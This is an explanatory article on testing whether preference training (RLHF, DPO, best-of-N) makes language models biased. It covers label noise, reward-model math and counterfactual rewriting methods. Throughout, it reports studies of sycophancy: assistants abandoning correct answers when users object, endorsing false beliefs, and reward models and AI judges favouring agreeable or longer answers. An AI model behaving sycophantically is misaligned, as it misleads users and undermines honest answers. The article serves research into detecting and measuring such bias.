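# Tests for systematic bias in language models trained on human preferences

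## What a tilt from human feedback is, and what can be mistaken for it

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, learn most of what they know by predicting text. One of the main ways developers then shape how the models answer is to have people compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Training moves the model towards the kind of answer they marked. The best-known version of this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Preference training is a broader term for any training on judgements of which of two answers is better.

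Mistakes in human judgements matter most when many judges make the same ones. If most judges favour longer answers, or answers that flatter them, the trained model can become biased too. Most tests for such a bias are easy to run but hard to interpret, because a model can be biased for reasons unrelated to feedback.

### From raw text to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of text, much of it from the web, to predict the next word or piece of a word. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge but no settled habit of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet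 gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that has been through the later stages of training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

Next, the model learns to imitate the answers in example dialogues written by people or stronger models. This teaches it the format of question and reply, along with whatever manners the examples contain.

The next step is to collect preference labels. The model produces two answers to a prompt, and a rater marks the better one. The rater may be a paid worker, a user of the product or another AI model. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

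From these labels developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, and the prediction depends only on the gap between them. If the scores are equal, the model predicts that raters will choose A half the time. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises that to 73%, and a gap of 2 to 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. The formula doesn't include the reason for a choice. If raters pick an answer 60% of the time, the fitted gap is about 0.4, whether they pick it because it is more accurate or because it is longer.

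In the last step, optimization, the language model (called the policy) writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that limits how far the policy drifts from its starting point. Direct preference optimization uses no separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, widening the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers relative to the starting model. Best-of-N selection doesn't change the policy. The policy writes N answers, and the user receives the one that the reward model scores highest. Any of these methods can carry a lean in the labels through to the answers people read, and optimization can enlarge it.

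Training has become more complex since OpenAI's InstructGPT set this pattern in 2022. Lambert describes newer pipelines that train several specialist models and then merge their skills into one model. In these pipelines, much of the reward comes from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Preference labels are only one influence on such a model, so any lean in its answers could come from more sources.

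### Bias, noise and difficulty

A preference label is meant to record a judgement, such as which answer is more helpful or more accurate. Feedback is biased when the labels consistently depart from that judgement. A tilt is a consistent lean in one direction in a model's scores or behaviour that better answers do not explain. If longer answers really are more complete, a reward model does not have a tilt just because it scores them higher. Biased labels can fail to produce a tilt because the bias is small or later training works against it. A model can also have a tilt when its labels were sound.

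The common biases are well known. Lambert's textbook lists sycophancy (endorsing what the user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy), a preference for long answers, formatting habits, and a tendency to judge an answer by its opening words. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adds confidence bias, where raters prefer a wrong answer because it is fluent.

Random label noise, unlike a tilt, consists of misclicks and lapses of attention that have no connection with any feature of the answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the simplest model of it, in which each label flips with a fixed probability. Suppose careful raters would choose the better answer 90% of the time. If one label in five flips, the share of labels favouring that answer drops to 74%. If two in five flip, it drops to 58%, and if half flip, it reaches 50% and the labels carry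 no information. At any flip rate below 50%, the better answer keeps its majority, and it can be identified with enough labels.

Task difficulty, meaning how often a rater or a model gets an item wrong when nothing pushes it towards a particular answer, also moves accuracy towards chance. *Whose Vote Should Count More*, by Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, models this for people labelling images by setting the log odds of a correct label equal to the rater's skill multiplied by the item's easiness. A rater with skill 1 is right 88% of the time at easiness 2 and 55% of the time at easiness 0.2. As easiness approaches zero, even an excellent rater is reduced to guessing. Noise and difficulty occur together in real data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes preference labels as noisier on complex or ambiguous prompts, so a single flip rate for a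 whole dataset is a simplification.

A bias that raters share doesn't average out in this way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through the arithmetic. The paper's concern is that stressful working conditions may shift what raters reward. That is still a hypothesis, but the arithmetic applies to any shift that raters have in common. Suppose raters would normally split evenly between two equally good answers, but a fifth of the labels come from raters who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose answer A. A then wins 53% of the comparisons. Collecting ten times as many labels would make the 53% estimate more precise, but wouldn't bring it back to 50%. A reward model that fits the labels exactly gives A an advantage of about 0.12, which is small for one pair but matters if the same kind of answer gains it across thousands of prompts.

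An ordinary accuracy figure can also mask bias. Ruvolo, Whitehill and Movellan's *Exploiting Structure in Crowdsourcing Tasks via Latent Factor Models* adds a bias term to the skill-and-easiness model, which raises a rater's accuracy when one class is correct and lowers it when the other is. In preference labels, the same term could describe a rater who favours the answer that agrees with the user. If this rater would be right 73% of the time without bias, a bias of 1 on the model's log-odds scale raises accuracy to 88% when the agreeing answer is right and lowers it to 50% when it is wrong. If the two cases are equally common, average accuracy is 69%, only slightly below the original 73%. A tester who looks only at the average will attribute the drop to slightly harder questions. The tester can see the bias only by splitting the errors according to which answer was correct.

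This separation is clearest in the labels and less clear in the reward model trained on them. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), a reward model whose training labels had been swapped at random half the time still tended to rank answers by length. A length tilt in a reward model is therefore weak evidence on its own that raters favoured longer answers.

### Errors that lean without a biased rater

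If a shop raises a price by 20% and later cuts it by 20%, the final price is 4% lower than the original, since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. It is tempting to think the price is back where it started, so hurried raters who are shown both answers will tend to make the same mistake and choose the wrong one. This can happen even if none of them prefers long, flattering or confident answers.

Ruvolo and colleagues call such items tricky. A moderately skilled rater is misled into choosing the wrong answer, while a naive rater who guesses does better. The model of Whitehill and colleagues cannot represent such items because it assumes that more skill always leads to more correct labels.

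The definitions above fit the price question imperfectly. Read literally, they count its labels as feedback bias, because the labels depart consistently from the judgement they were meant to record, and a model that learns from them will learn bad arithmetic. But the direction of the error comes from the question, so we can't infer from it whether these raters reward agreement, length or confidence. To show that they do, a tester has to name the feature in advance and find the effect across many items, including some where the correct answer has the feature. On the price question, a tester could write the correct answer in a confident tone and the wrong one in a hesitant tone, then swap the tones. If raters prefer the wrong answer in both versions, the item is probably tricky. If they prefer whichever answer sounds confident, they are probably biased towards confidence.

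The problem is harder to solve for agreement because users fall for the same tempting answers as raters. On tricky questions, the same answer often both agrees with the user and repeats a popular mistake. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) list common misconceptions as one source of bad labels and note that mistakes can be correlated across raters. A test that includes only users with popular false beliefs cannot show whether the model is agreeing with the user or repeating a popular mistake. The test also needs users who are wrong in unpopular ways, and some who are right.

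Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, call a failure sycophantic when the prompt conveys a false belief and the answer endorses it. They exclude competency failures, which occur even when the prompt conveys no belief. This distinction is right, but their formula counts every endorsement of a false belief, including those from a model that would have made the same mistake anyway. To subtract those, a tester has to ask the same question again without conveying a belief.

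### Where to look, and what else could explain it

A tester can look for a tilt in the labels, the reward model or the policy. Casper and colleagues group the problems of RLHF under the same three headings. Labels are closest to the supposed cause of the tilt but furthest from what users experience. Users experience the policy's behaviour, but every stage of training affects it. The reward model lies between the two, though direct preference optimization produces no separate reward model to inspect. Access often determines which of the three a tester can examine. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

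Suppose a user asks an assistant the price question, and it correctly replies that the price is now 4% lower. The user writes back that this doesn't sound right and gives no reason. The assistant apologises and says the price is back where it started.

If feedback is the cause, raters have tended to prefer replies that back down, the reward model has learned to score those replies higher, and optimization has made them common. The assistant should then back down more often after preference training than before it, on easy questions as well as hard ones. The labels on similar conversations should show that raters preferred replies that backed down, even where the first answer was correct. Four other explanations fit the same conversation.

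One alternative explanation is difficulty. Perhaps the assistant was unsure of the answer and would get this question right six times in ten. If its second attempt were a fresh draw, a correct first answer would turn into a wrong one 40% of the time and a wrong first answer into a correct one 60% of the time, regardless of the user's opinion. If difficulty is the cause, reversals should cluster on hard questions, and a neutral request to answer again should produce about as many of them as an expression of doubt. We can learn little from the direction of the reversals here, because most wrong second attempts at the price question will give the tempting answer anyway. Some extra reversals after doubt may even be reasonable, since an objection is weak evidence of a mistake. A tester wants to separate how well the assistant tells right answers from wrong ones (its sensitivity) from how readily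 it gives way (its criterion).

The model may also have had the habit before preference training. Web text is full of people who apologise when challenged, and the dialogues the model learned to imitate may contain assistants that do the same. In that case the model should back down about as often before preference training as after it. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that sycophancy also arises in pretrained models, that RLHF can amplify it in some cases, and that it was unclear how far RLHF causes it. It is quite possible that pretraining supplies the habit and preference training strengthens it.

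A tilt in the labels may also reflect what people really want. Lambert contrasts asking who the president is, which has a right answer, with choosing between two poems about an optimistic goldfish, which does not. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) remark in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that for matters of taste there may be no true reward to depart from, and that a tilt may be what the labels were meant to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, separate genuine preferences from choices that people construct on the spot, answers they give without holding any view, and artifacts of how someone asked the question. Genuine preferences tend to stay stable over time and across equivalent wordings, and to predict what people actually choose. But stable answers alone don't show that the labels measure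 the intended preference, because a rater who always misreads "helpful" as "informative" will also answer consistently.

In the assistant's case, this explanation predicts that raters will still prefer the response that backs down, even when they know the first answer was correct and have time to think. It is hard to believe they would prefer the wrong arithmetic, but they could plausibly prefer the tone, since people may well want an assistant to take an objection graciously and keep its answer. A test that compares politely giving in with curtly refusing can't separate a preference for politeness from a preference for giving in.

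The last explanation is chance. Assistants usually sample their answers at random, so even twenty conversations show little. If two assistants both give way 30% of the time and a tester asks each of them twenty questions, one will appear to give way at least 15 percentage points more often than the other in roughly four such comparisons out of ten. If the gap is due to chance alone, it should shrink or change sign on fresh questions. The risk of a false finding grows with the number of features a tester checks. Somebody who checks length, flattery, confidence and thirty other features will probably find an apparent tilt in at least one of them by chance.

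## How biased preference labels become biased behaviour

Bias in the preference labels reaches users in two steps, first through the reward model and then through optimization. Shapira and colleagues analyse both steps in the case of sycophancy. They start with optimization, treating the reward model's scores as fixed, and then work back to the labels.

### How optimization changes the share of agreeing answers

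Suppose a user asks the price question from the previous section and adds, "I think the price is back where it started." Some of the model's possible answers agree with the user, and the rest correct the mistake. Optimization changes how common each kind is, starting from the base policy. Here, "base policy" means the model just before optimization, not the pretrained base model.

Maximizing the average reward, minus the penalty for drifting from the base policy, has an exact solution:

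$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer, $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of optimization. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by the weight $e^{\beta r}$. Dividing by $Z$, the average weight of the base policy's answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. If $\beta$ is 1 and one answer scores one point more than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7.

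It follows that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when, among the base policy's own answers, it tends to go with a high weight. Let $g$ be 1 for answers that show the behaviour and 0 for the others. The change in how often the behaviour occurs is a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

The equation holds for a confident tone or great length as well as for agreement.

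Let $p$ be the share of the base policy's answers that agree with the user, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. Optimization changes the share of agreeing answers by $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)/Z$, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$.

The simplest case is a constant reward gap, where every agreeing answer scores $\Delta$ more than every correcting one. The odds of agreement then grow by a factor of $e^{\beta\Delta}$, which is 2.72 when $\beta\Delta$ is 1. With that factor, a base agreement rate of 30% rises to about 54% (odds of 0.43 become 1.16), while a base rate of 1% rises only to about 2.7%.

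| Agreement before | Agreement after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | +1.7 |
| 10% | 23.2% | +13.2 |
| 30% | 53.8% | +23.8 |
| 50% | 73.1% | +23.1 |
| 90% | 96.1% | +6.1 |

In practice, scores also vary among the agreeing answers and among the correcting ones. When optimization is weak, only the average score of each group matters, and the rate of agreeing answers changes from its base rate $p$ by roughly $\beta\, p(1-p)$ times the mean gap (the agreeing average minus the correcting average). With a mean gap of 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the rate rises from 30% to about 32%.

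Stronger optimization gives more weight to the highest scores, so a few outliers can reverse the direction in which training shifts behaviour. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which every agreeing answer scores 1 and almost every correcting answer scores 0, but a rare correction scores much higher. If one correction in a hundred scores 5, agreeing answers still score 0.95 higher on average. A model that agreed 30% of the time before training would then agree 39% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$, but only 1.4% under the stronger optimization of $\beta = 2$, because the rare correction gets most of the weight. A rare, very high-scoring agreeing answer would have the opposite effect.

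Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule, but uses an answer's rank instead of its score. When N is 16, the top-ranked answer becomes 16 times as likely, while an answer in the middle of the ranking becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The result therefore depends on which kind of answer is more common at the very top of the ranking.

### Why the same bias shows most on hard questions

Each row of the table has the same reward gap and optimization strength, so the raters' bias is identical throughout. The behaviour changes most where the base policy sometimes agreed with the mistake and sometimes didn't, because a model that almost never agrees has few agreeing answers for training to promote, and one that nearly always agrees has little room to get worse.

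This complicates a prediction from the previous section, because biased feedback makes a model give way mostly on hard questions, just as difficulty alone would. On easy questions, the bias in the table would add fewer than two agreeing answers in every hundred, which a small test would probably miss. A tester can partly correct for this by comparing log odds, which rise by exactly 1 in every row, but log odds are hard to estimate near 0% or 100%, so the easy questions would still require a lot of data.

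The $p$ in the formula is only partly entangled with task difficulty, because $p$ is the agreement rate when the prompt contains the user's belief, while task difficulty is the error rate without it. A model might make few arithmetic errors on its own and still often agree with a user's wrong answer.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when the push towards a wrong answer came from a user's suggestion in the prompt rather than from training. The study took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and grouped them by how firmly the model held its answer. Adding a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" shifted the log odds towards the wrong option by broadly similar amounts in every group, varying by at most a factor of two or three. The correct answer's lead varied much more,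 so it largely determined whether the model switched.

In conversation, firmness often gave no such protection. When the user named a wrong option after the model had answered, the post-trained OLMo-2 models changed their answers on all of their firmest items. A modest reward gap can't make a rare behaviour this common, since even raising agreement from 1% to 50% requires a $\beta\Delta$ of about 4.6. Either the gap is very large in such conversations, or an earlier stage of training had already made agreement common.

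### From the labels to the reward gap

The reward gap comes from comparisons in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake. Shapira and colleagues call these mixed pairs. A comparison between two agreeing answers can't show whether raters prefer agreement to correction. To summarize the mixed pairs, they take the log odds that raters choose the agreeing answer in each one, and average them:

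$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{1 - P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}\right]$$

If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly and there are unlimited labels, this mixed-pair bias statistic equals the mean reward gap. Raters who choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time in every mixed pair produce a gap of 1, which gives the changes in the table when $\beta$ is 1. A much weaker bias can have the same effect if optimization is stronger. The raters in the previous section who chose one answer 53% of the time produced a gap of 0.12, so $\beta\Delta$ reaches 1 when $\beta$ is about 8.

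The statistic measures a preference for the user's side, so it can be positive both for users who think a policy has failed and for users who think it has worked.

The gap can be negative even when most raters prefer agreement, because log odds give great weight to lopsided defeats. Suppose that 80% of the agreeing answers are plausible and beat a correction 70% of the time, while the other 20% are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 56% of comparisons. The plausible answers have log odds of +0.85 and the absurd ones −4.6, so the average is −0.24 and the reward model scores agreement lower than correction on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen with any majority short of 100%, if the defeats are lopsided enough.

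However, a negative mean gap is not very reassuring in this example, because a tester who has only the average scores would miss a rise in agreement. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, a base agreement rate of 30% falls to 29.9%. At a $\beta$ of 1, it rises to about 45%, because training discards the absurd answers and promotes the plausible ones.

When raters' preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the bias statistic and the mean gap in the best-fitting scores can have opposite signs. In another constructed case, two agreeing answers are almost tied with each other, yet one beats a particular correction 98% of the time and the other only 13% of the time. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce these preferences. The bias statistic is +0.32, while the best-fitting scores have a mean gap of −0.07.

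The statistic still gives the right sign if the bias is large compared with the model's error. Suppose all choice probabilities in mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted probabilities are off by two percentage points on average. Then any $B$ above 0.22 guarantees a positive gap. A $B$ of 0.22 corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing answer about 56% of the time in every mixed pair.

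### Evidence that raters favour agreement

The mathematics shows what a bias in the labels would do, but not whether raters have one. The best-known evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, concision and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices when the others were equal.

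The regression predicted 71.3% of choices on unseen pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the most predictive features, and it remained so when the researchers left out parts of the data or other features. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, so the preference for agreement was at most about 56% to 44%. This corresponds to a reward gap of at most 0.24, which would produce the effect in the table only if $\beta$ were about 4.

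This estimate depends on GPT-4's ability to judge which answer was more truthful. It also includes conversations in which the user was right, so choosing the answer that agreed was not a mistake. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated these cases by using a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid. They then measured how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other, minus how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 points in votes from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

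Much of this preference was appropriate. On valid factual claims, the difference was over 14 points in the first two datasets. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data, and 2.3 in the other direction in Community Alignment. Some raters reward agreement with claims that deserve correction, but this doesn't mean every preference dataset has this bias.

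Raters can also choose answers that agree with the user because they can't tell that the answers are wrong. In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. They generated thousands of answers agreeing with each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, so these answers were unusually persuasive. Crowdworkers without internet access then compared them with answers that corrected the user and explained why the user was wrong. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 showed a similar pattern, preferring the answer that agreed with the user 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

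This links bias to difficulty in a second way. On a hard question, the base policy is likely to write more answers that agree with the user, and raters are less able to reject them. Hard questions may therefore have both a higher starting rate of agreement and a larger reward gap, even if raters don't particularly like agreement.

### Raters who wrote the prompt

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Raters may like answers that seem supportive of the user, even when they don't share the user's belief. They may also share the belief and choose the answer they think is right.

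The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. Somebody who thinks the price is back where it started will probably reject the correction. An independent rater might make the same mistake, but many won't. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but don't test, that training on labels from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than training on labels from independent raters.

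The existing evidence is mixed. The crowdworkers in the misconception experiment were not the users who held the false beliefs, but they sometimes preferred the agreeing answer, so raters can show the bias without having written the prompt. The large difference on invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture, since people there vote on answers to their own prompts. But the Anthropic data, where crowdworkers chose answers in the role of the user, had a much smaller difference on those claims and a slightly larger one overall. The datasets also differ in their topics, answers and instructions. A direct test would show the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to other raters.

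### Measuring the tilt in reward models

Shapira and colleagues next tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction. They took questions from trivia and common-misconception benchmarks and added a suggestion or challenge from the user. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's stance and 64 when told to put factual accuracy first. Three reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters scored the answers. A prompt had a positive tilt if the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

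The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but roughly 30 to 40% of prompts had a positive tilt, meaning that the reward models favoured giving way to the user. This share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested one.

The exact percentage should be treated with some caution. With 64 answers of each kind, the standard error of the gap is about 0.18 standard deviations of the scores. A prompt whose true gap is 0.1 standard deviations in favour of correction would therefore show a positive tilt nearly 30% of the time. Some prompts also have no mistake to correct. One asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue, so a higher score for agreement would be harmless. In one of the listed templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreement should score higher.

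A more serious problem is that the two sets of answers may differ in style. The instruction to agree also barred the model from admitting that the user could be wrong, which probably made the agreeing answers more confident and encouraging. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have scored this style higher, and they did not control for length or sentiment. The theory also concerns the answers the base policy gives without such instructions, which may differ from the ones tested.

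A second experiment partly addresses this last concern. The researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt, had a different model write ordinary answers to them, and used the reward model to choose the best of N. As N grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive tilt and less often on prompts with a negative tilt. The sign measured on the elicited answers therefore predicted the direction of drift for another model's answers. But the experiment doesn't show why the reward model preferred the answers it chose. The result would be the same if the reward model favoured confidence and agreeing answers were more confident in both experiments. A policy trained against the reward may also come to write answers unlike any in the test.

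The direction of drift can vary even with a single reward model. When Sharma and colleagues applied best-of-N selection with the reward model behind Claude 2, fewer of the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem as N grew. Such answers became more common during reinforcement learning for Claude 2. The covariance formula allows for this difference because the result depends on the base policy's answers as well as on the reward.

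### Where real training departs from the analysis

The analysis assumes unlimited labels, a reward model that can represent any set of scores, and optimization that reaches the exact solution. It also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Training on one kind of question can therefore change the model's answers to another, and a model can become sycophantic even if the labels contain no preference for agreement.

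*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines OLMo 3, an open model trained on preference pairs written by other models. After direct preference optimization, the model abandoned correct answers under pressure 32% of the time, up from 12%. This happened even though, when only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time. Judging by those pairs alone, the labels should have discouraged sycophancy.

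The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers. In about half the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model that was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small model that wrote the rejected one. Training on these pairs alone raised the sycophancy rate to 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6%. The trained model had learned a difference between the two writers that was hardly visible in any single pair. This shows that a tester can't rule out bias by checking the labels for agreement, but it doesn't show that human raters are unbiased, because the labels didn't come from humans.

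Preference training doesn't always increase sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families on three benchmarks and found that sycophancy rose during this training in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

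## Changing one feature of an answer and watching the score

The easiest way to look for bias in a reward model is to score many answers and check whether those with a certain feature, such as greater length, score higher, but this can get the direction of the bias wrong. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested a public reward model, AllenAI-Llama-8B. On a general benchmark, its scores tended to rise with the length of the answer (rank correlation 0.37). But when given a right and a wrong answer to school mathematics questions, the model preferred the right answer 81% of the time when that answer was concise and only 56% of the time after a language model had rewritten it at greater length.

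The two tests use different questions, so both results can be true. But a tester who had seen only the correlation would have expected the longer version to win more often.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Long answers differ from short ones in more than length. They may cover more of the question, or come more often from stronger models, so a reward model that is insensitive to length can still score them higher on average. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, call the simple comparison of averages the naive estimate:

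$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid W=0]$$

Here $R$ is the score, and $W$ is 1 for answers with the feature and 0 for answers without it. More data makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the influence of other properties that tend to occur with the feature.

Reber and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated answers for helpfulness and complexity, to demonstrate the problem. They drew a series of samples in which helpful answers were increasingly likely to be complex, and scored them all with the same reward model. The naive estimate of how strongly the model rewards helpfulness kept growing across the samples.

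A regression can adjust for other features, as Sharma and colleagues did with their 23, but only for those that somebody thought to measure. A more direct approach is to take one answer and change the feature. Two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, in one feature only are a counterfactual pair. If $Y(1)$ is the version with the feature and $Y(0)$ the version without it, the average difference in their scores is the average treatment effect:

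$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[R(Y(1)) - R(Y(0))]$$

The average effect depends on which answers the tester starts with. Adding detail to one-line answers may raise their scores a lot, while cutting detail from long answers barely lowers them. Reber and colleagues therefore also estimate the effect separately for answers that have the feature and answers that lack it, and the two estimates can differ substantially.

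### Rewriting an answer twice

Perfect counterfactual pairs don't exist for most features of a text. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes them as intractable and uses approximations generated by a language model instead. Reber and colleagues also use a language model, asking it, for example, to make an answer longer without changing anything else.

GPT-4o, the rewriter in this study, also makes changes it wasn't asked to make, such as correcting typos. To show how this can distort the measured effect, the researchers added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. A review's first letter should make almost no difference to its score, so the true effect is close to zero. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, then rewrote the result to begin with a vowel again.

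| Version | Begins with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The typos in the original lower its score by 2 points, and the rewriter removed them. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore wrongly suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Neither rewrite has typos, so comparing the two gives the correct effect of zero.

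The same reasoning works for any side effect of rewriting. Suppose the feature adds $\tau$ to the score and everything else in the text contributes $q$. An original with the feature scores $\tau + q$. The first rewrite removes the feature and replaces the rest of the wording, so it scores $q'$. The second rewrite restores the feature and scores $\tau + q''$. The two possible comparisons are then:

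$$\text{original} - \text{first rewrite} = \tau + (q - q')$$

$$\text{second rewrite} - \text{first rewrite} = \tau + (q'' - q')$$

In the first line, $q$ comes from the original writer and $q'$ from the rewriter, so their difference doesn't average out however many answers the tester uses. In the second line, both come from the rewriter, so if its habits are the same in both directions, the difference averages to zero and leaves $\tau$. Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators (RATE) is based on this double rewrite. For originals that lack the feature, RATE adds it, then removes it, and subtracts the score after removal from the score after addition.

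Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average under two conditions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and their contribution to the score must add to the rest. For example, a typo must lower the score by the same amount in a long answer as in a short one. Neither condition is certain to hold. If each rewrite polished the text a little, for example, the second would score higher than the first. This would raise the estimate for originals that have the feature and lower it for those that lack it, so the errors would cancel out if the tester started with equal numbers of each.

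In the experiment with film reviews, both the naive estimate and the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the share of misspelled words grew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the reward model with a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative. A review's length should hardly affect the program's output. When the researchers made the positive reviews longer on average, the naive estimate changed a lot, while the double-rewrite estimate again stayed near zero.

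With real reward models, the naive estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than RATE's. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive estimates. In one of their examples, an answer about why it feels good to shake your limbs after stretching scored 0.113, a longer rewrite scored 0.127, and a second rewrite that shortened it again scored 0.138. The extra length seems to raise the score by 0.013 when the longer version is compared with the original, but to lower it by 0.011 when it is compared with the second rewrite. Even the second comparison isn't clean, because the original contained a placeholder for a web link, which the first rewrite kept and the second removed. RATE relies on such accidental differences averaging out over many answers.

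### Do reward models favour a feature more than people do?

An effect on the score doesn't by itself show bias, since the feature may make answers better. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore gave the same rewritten pairs to reward models and to people. They tested length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

The researchers tested each feature on 100 queries. For length, structure and jargon, these were real questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used 78 human-written questions about language-processing research and generated 22 similar ones. They chose scientific questions because a vague answer to one is clearly worse. GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote the answer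 to strengthen the feature, and then rewrote that version to weaken the feature again. The two rewrites formed the pair.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Online workers from the United States and the United Kingdom judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions needed expertise. Removing ties and three-way splits left 85 to 98 pairs per feature, so each rate below has a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points.

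They summarized the results with two measures. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the model scores the version with more of the feature higher in pair $i$, and 0 otherwise. Let $h_i$ be the same for the human majority.

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \qquad\qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

Skew is how often the model prefers the version with more of the feature, and human skew is how often the majority does. Miscalibration is how often the model and the majority choose differently. (Elsewhere the word usually describes probabilities that don't match how often things happen.)

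The models' skew should be compared with people's preferences rather than with 50%. Four reward models preferred the more list-like answer in 89.5% of pairs on average, but people preferred it equally often, so the models had no tilt towards lists relative to people. For jargon, the models' skew was 47.5%, close to an even split, but people chose the jargon only 20.9% of the time, a gap of about 27 points. For length, the models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and people 33.7%, a gap of 26 points.

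The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. The rate was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, but only about 15% for list structure. Three language models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also disagreed with people, most of all on length and vagueness. In the sycophancy comparisons, the judges preferred the more agreeable answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

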